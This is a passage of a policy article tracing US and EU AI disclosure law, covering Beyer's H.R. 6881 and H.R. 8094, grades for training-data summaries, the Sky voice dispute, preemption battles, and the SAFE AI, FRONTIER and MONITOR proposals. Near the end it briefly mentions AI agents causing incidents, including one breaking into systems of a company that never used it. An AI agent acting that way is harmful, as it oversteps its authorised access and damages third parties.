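By early December 2026 the count had risen to 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind that study. The prospect of fines probably contributed a good deal to the increase. Mondaq notes that they can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The researchers also listed 46 models that they believed needed a summary but had none that they could find. Several were IBM's Granite models, although IBM had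 scored highest in the 2025 transparency index. A company can evidently disclose a lot in its own way and still not produce the document that a law requires, or at least not put it where people can find it.

The researchers grade each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. The French company Pleias received an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus model received an A and an A+. The largest companies did worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Microsoft's Phi-4 a D and an F. These are one group's grades on its own scale, but anyone can check them against the summaries, which are public.

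OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more specific than the company's California statement, though its detail is still limited. It gives ranges for the amount of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. It gives the latest date of data collection, 6 August 2026, and names the company's web crawler, GPTBot, which website owners can block. It also discloses that OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings.

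But the summary names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. OpenAI filled the field for the most relevant domain names with categories such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but named no domains, which on its face doesn't meet the requirement. The company ticked "Other" instead of yes or no when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders.

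OpenAI gave precise answers where the form offered size ranges or required a date, and mostly general ones where it allowed free text. Copying the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" into American law would not by itself produce detail, but a form with narrow questions might, if the FTC rejected evasive answers. The EU has not yet shown that it will reject them. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance, but no fine had become public by early December 2026.

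### The "Sky" voice

In May 2024, the bill could not have provided the answers Beyer said it "would ensure" about OpenAI's "Sky" voice, which Scarlett Johansson said sounded like hers. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day he introduced it, the FTC could have taken until September 2024 to issue the rules, which would have applied from December.

Even if the rules had been in force and had covered the model behind Sky, Johansson might not have learned from a disclosure whether OpenAI had trained it on recordings of her. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI describes its audio as "publicly available" conversation, narration and instruction. More than a million hours of such material could easily include her interviews, but the description doesn't confirm or rule that out.

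She might also have wanted to know whether OpenAI had chosen another actress because of the resemblance, but no item on the bill's list covers casting. The company could truthfully have written that it used recordings by professional actors, whatever its reasons for hiring them. The copyright provision would not have helped either, because American copyright law protects a recording but not the sound of a person's voice.

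The bill could have been more useful for confidential disclosures than for public ones. Under the item on personal data, the FTC could have required OpenAI to submit the names of its voice actors confidentially, then checked the company's account without exposing the other actress to publicity. The 2026 bill's item on sources no longer mentions personal data. Elsewhere in the press release that ARLnow printed, Beyer's office made a more modest claim that is much closer to what the bill could deliver. It said the information would help copyright owners "begin to determine" whether a model's training data included their work.

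## Objections, the failure to reach a vote, and the second attempt

H.R. 6881 never got beyond its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. BillTrack50 (2023), a website that tracks legislation, lists no later action before the bill died on 3 January 2025. Beyer had four cosponsors, all Democrats, according to the U.S. Congress record.

### Why the committee did not act

The record gives only dates, so any explanation of why the bill stalled is partly guesswork. The obvious explanation is partisan. Republicans held the House majority and chaired its committees, and a chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. A Republican chair had little reason to take up this one, which had no Republican sponsor and would have given new rulemaking power to the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, a Biden appointee whom many Republicans accused of overreach.

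Most House bills die in committee, including many that face little opposition, so this bill's failure to reach a vote is weak evidence that members considered mandatory disclosure and rejected it. Members also introduce bills to state a position and learn who objects. Beyer seems to have used this one that way, since he later introduced a version that differed in most of its details. He also needed a new partner, because Eshoo retired at the end of the 118th Congress.

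The 2026 bill, H.R. 8094, is a rough test of the party explanation. It had a Republican sponsor from the start and went to the same committee, again under a Republican chair. Five months later, on 30 August 2026, the U.S. Congress record still listed no action after the referral. Republican sponsorship was evidently not enough to get a vote. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 Congress was also arguing over much larger AI bills, and a chair could reasonably hold back a narrow one until that argument was settled.

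### Two Republicans and a different argument

Mike Lawler of New York introduced H.R. 8094 with Beyer and Sara Jacobs on 26 March 2026. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania signed on a week later, and his spokeswoman called the bill "a serious bipartisan step", as Bloomberg Government reported. Lawler and Fitzpatrick were among the few House Republicans whose districts Kamala Harris had carried in the 2024 presidential election, so their support is a poor guide to how the rest of the party would vote.

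The sponsors had also changed their pitch. In 2023 they talked about copyright lawsuits and biased answers. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Beyer repeated his point about rejected loans, but Jacobs argued that trust would decide "the global AI race", and Lawler tied disclosure to national security and American leadership in innovation. Jacobs's and Lawler's arguments are closer to the Trump administration's priorities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington foreign policy think tank CSIS, describes the administration as concentrating on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing regulation it considers burdensome. A Republican seeking that White House's support can argue that disclosure helps the United States compete, whereas appealing to session musicians' royalties probably wouldn't help.

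Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors had held many conversations with foundation model developers and had tried to "minimize objections". He said he wanted companies to offer some insight into how they train and test their models, but not to give away their "secret sauce", meaning their algorithms and mathematics.

He did not say which changes the companies had asked for. Several would plausibly have pleased them, including the much higher user threshold, the right to redact and the removal of copyright from the disclosure list. But the 2026 bill would also make the FTC require items it previously only had to consider, which no developer is likely to have asked for. The rewrite looks more like a trade, with firmer duties that would apply to fewer companies and be less useful to copyright owners.

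The change in endorsers fits this reading. SAG-AFTRA supported both versions. The Authors Guild and Universal Music backed the 2023 bill but are not among the 2026 endorsers that Jacobs's office named. That list instead includes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, and Mental Health America, a nonprofit. Authors and record companies had narrower bills to support by then, so their absence needn't mean that they disliked the new text. But the sponsors still said that the bill would help artists and creators, a claim that had become harder to defend.

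### Industry's conditional welcome

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, said that its members supported federal transparency rules that build public trust and speed up innovation. This general support did not commit them to any particular bill, and Bloomberg Government did not report that TechNet had endorsed H.R. 8094.

Companies were asking for a single federal standard to replace separate rules in states such as California, New York and Colorado. Some of those state rules overlap with the bill's requirements. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed to the bill's resemblance to California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish key information about their models, including a framework for managing risk. A federal disclosure law that left such state laws in place would add to developers' reporting requirements. The sponsors' announcement did not promise to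 override any state law, so the bill offered companies less than they wanted.

The warmest commercial support came from Credo AI, a start-up that helps businesses adopt AI responsibly. Its policy director, Akanksha Ray, said that the bill was "getting a lot right". Credo's customers buy and use models that other companies build, and the bill would give them better information about those models for free. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, noted that OpenAI and Google already published safety frameworks and some documentation, and said that a federal rule would clarify and standardise that work. She objected to treating disclosure as an extra burden because she thought people would not accept the technology without it.

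### A political FTC

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group friendly to the technology industry. He thought companies might welcome a federal standard but distrust the agency writing it. Critics were accusing the FTC of becoming politicised, and President Trump had dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

The worry has some merit because the FTC would decide which disclosures become public, how detailed they must be and, in disputed cases, whether a model "could pose" a significant risk to civil rights or consumer protection. A commission that wanted to target a particular company could interpret that last criterion broadly. The required yearly review would also give each new majority on the commission an early chance to rewrite the rules.

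Bogen's point about standardisation does not answer this, since a standard form is only as neutral as the agency that designs and enforces it. A better reply is to put more of the detail into the statute. The 2026 bill does some of this by fixing the list of subjects and the starting thresholds, and companies could challenge an unreasonable rule in court. Congress could also specify what counts as a sufficient data summary or which models present a significant risk. Both versions presumably left those questions to the FTC because they are the hardest in the bill.

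### An invitation to sue?

Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed aimed less at transparency than at creating "further avenues for litigation" against AI. He also thought it ran counter to the White House's goals.

This misdescribes the bill's text in one respect, because neither version lets a private person sue over a missing or inadequate disclosure. But disclosures can lead to lawsuits under other laws. A photographer who learns that a developer collected pictures from her agency's website has a reason to consult a lawyer. If a published summary is false, customers or investors may argue that it misled them. Companies' lawyers would consider both risks when drafting the summaries, which helps explain why those that California and the EU already require are often vague.

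Levine's charge fits the 2023 bill much better than H.R. 8094, the bill he was discussing. H.R. 8094 lacks the earlier bill's item on copyright, so it would give plaintiffs much less to use in a lawsuit.

Whether more lawsuits would be bad depends on their merit. Disclosure would reveal some uses that courts allow and some that they don't, and it could also persuade some owners that they have no case. Levine's fear that litigation could hold back the industry is reasonable if courts are likely to award enormous damages for conduct that does little harm. The remedy would be to change copyright law, since keeping the facts from owners blocks good claims as well as bad ones.

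His appeal to the White House is also only half right. The administration advised Congress to avoid legislation that could hinder AI, but also to strengthen protections for creators, minors and people who pay electricity bills. A White House official said only that the administration was happy to engage with bills consistent with its framework, which did not commit it to supporting or opposing H.R. 8094.

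### The fight over state laws

The larger obstacle in 2026 was preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order seeking to stop states from regulating AI, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a uniform national framework, arguing that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led a group of six senators in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, according to his office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*. Maui Now reported that the bill would keep the government from withholding federal funds from states that regulate AI.

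Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat to sign on to a bill preempting state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announced hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce a bill.

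The draft proposed barring states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use AI. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

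This looked like a bad deal for the copyright owners who had supported H.R. 6881. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call and cited in Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026), the laws the draft would displace included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. An audit for catastrophic risk might establish whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but auditors would have no reason to find out whose novels the model was trained on. Although the AB 2013 summaries are vague, creators would have lost them and gained nothing comparable from the audits.

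The draft did show how a small bill like H.R. 8094 might become law without a vote of its own. Obernolte and Trahan had included text from several other bipartisan bills, including one to make the government's AI testing centre permanent in law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Ray of Credo AI had suggested a similar route in April, when she called H.R. 8094 a "positive addition to a national framework". A package that froze state laws on AI development would need some federal disclosure rule to replace them, and Beyer had already drafted one.

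That route depended on the package passing, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections from industry, civil society and labour groups, but called the package the best chance yet for significant federal action. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee.

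Obernolte and Trahan then introduced its central part, the oversight of the most advanced models, as a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In September, Senate negotiators were still pursuing preemption. They were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm) and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

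### A disclosure bill in the Senate

On 24 September 2026, two Democrats, Schatz and Chris Coons of Delaware, and two Republicans, Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma, brought forward their own transparency bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. This basic design resembles that of H.R. 8094.

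Concern about children's safety had led the senators to the subject. In December 2025 the same four wrote to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, about reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children. They asked for timely, consistent disclosures when companies release models and for long-term research into chatbots' psychological effects. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, 2025) quotes them describing model and system cards as the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI.

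The comparison to nutrition labels is a good one, partly because it shows that model cards lack common rules. Shoppers can compare two cereals because regulators decide which nutrients the labels must list and in what units. A request from four senators for better cards would not create such rules, but an agency with the power to prescribe the cards' contents could.

Britt and Lankford gave mandatory disclosure Republican support in the Senate. Their Democratic partners would be unlikely to give up state laws in exchange for a disclosure requirement, since Schatz had led the GUARDRAILS Act and Coons had cosponsored it.

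### Beyond disclosure

By then some supporters of disclosure were asking for much more. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups cited whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents involving AI agents, and argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal safety standards. They also wanted independent auditors to examine the models and states to remain free to add their own rules.

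Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed H.R. 8094 six months earlier, when its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, argued that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety and privacy. The two positions are compatible, because the letter criticised voluntary disclosure and H.R. 8094 would make disclosure compulsory. But this incentive works only if customers notice a poor safety record and go elsewhere. That is plausible when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but much less so when an AI agent breaks into the systems of a company that never chose to use it.

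On 19 November, Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from the developers of the most advanced models. It would also provide civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer cited recent AI incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons for urgency. The three released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026).

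By then it was competing with two other proposals, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan and the MONITOR Act from Adam Schiff. Schiff, now a senator, had introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in the House in 2024. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Regulator | Main demand on developers | Power to block a model |
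|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | FTC | Disclose information about training, tests and risks | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Undergo evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Obtain approval before release, with independent evaluation | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department | Meet government safety standards, with government evaluators inside the company | Yes |

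The SAFE AI Act draft would go furthest, making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and letting the regulator limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered its biggest weakness. The draft was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, because Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

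None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable, and it was one compared with the June draft. But the White House still wanted uniform rules, and any bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Moving the work from the FTC to the Commerce Department would not remove Chilson's concern about politics, because the commerce secretary serves in the president's cabinet.

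These proposals overlap with H.R. 8094 but would not replace it. A government evaluator could learn far more about a dangerous capability than any published card would show. But the SAFE AI Act announcement does not mention training data sources or copyright, and a safety regulator would have little reason to ask about them or about many ordinary consumer concerns, such as whether a company keeps what its users type.

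H.R. 8094 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Beyer could then reintroduce it, but it would need a new number and committee referral. Democrats take control of both chambers that month, so the bill's lead sponsor would for the first time belong to the party that chairs the committee. He would also have to decide how much effort to put into a disclosure bill while promoting a far stronger one.
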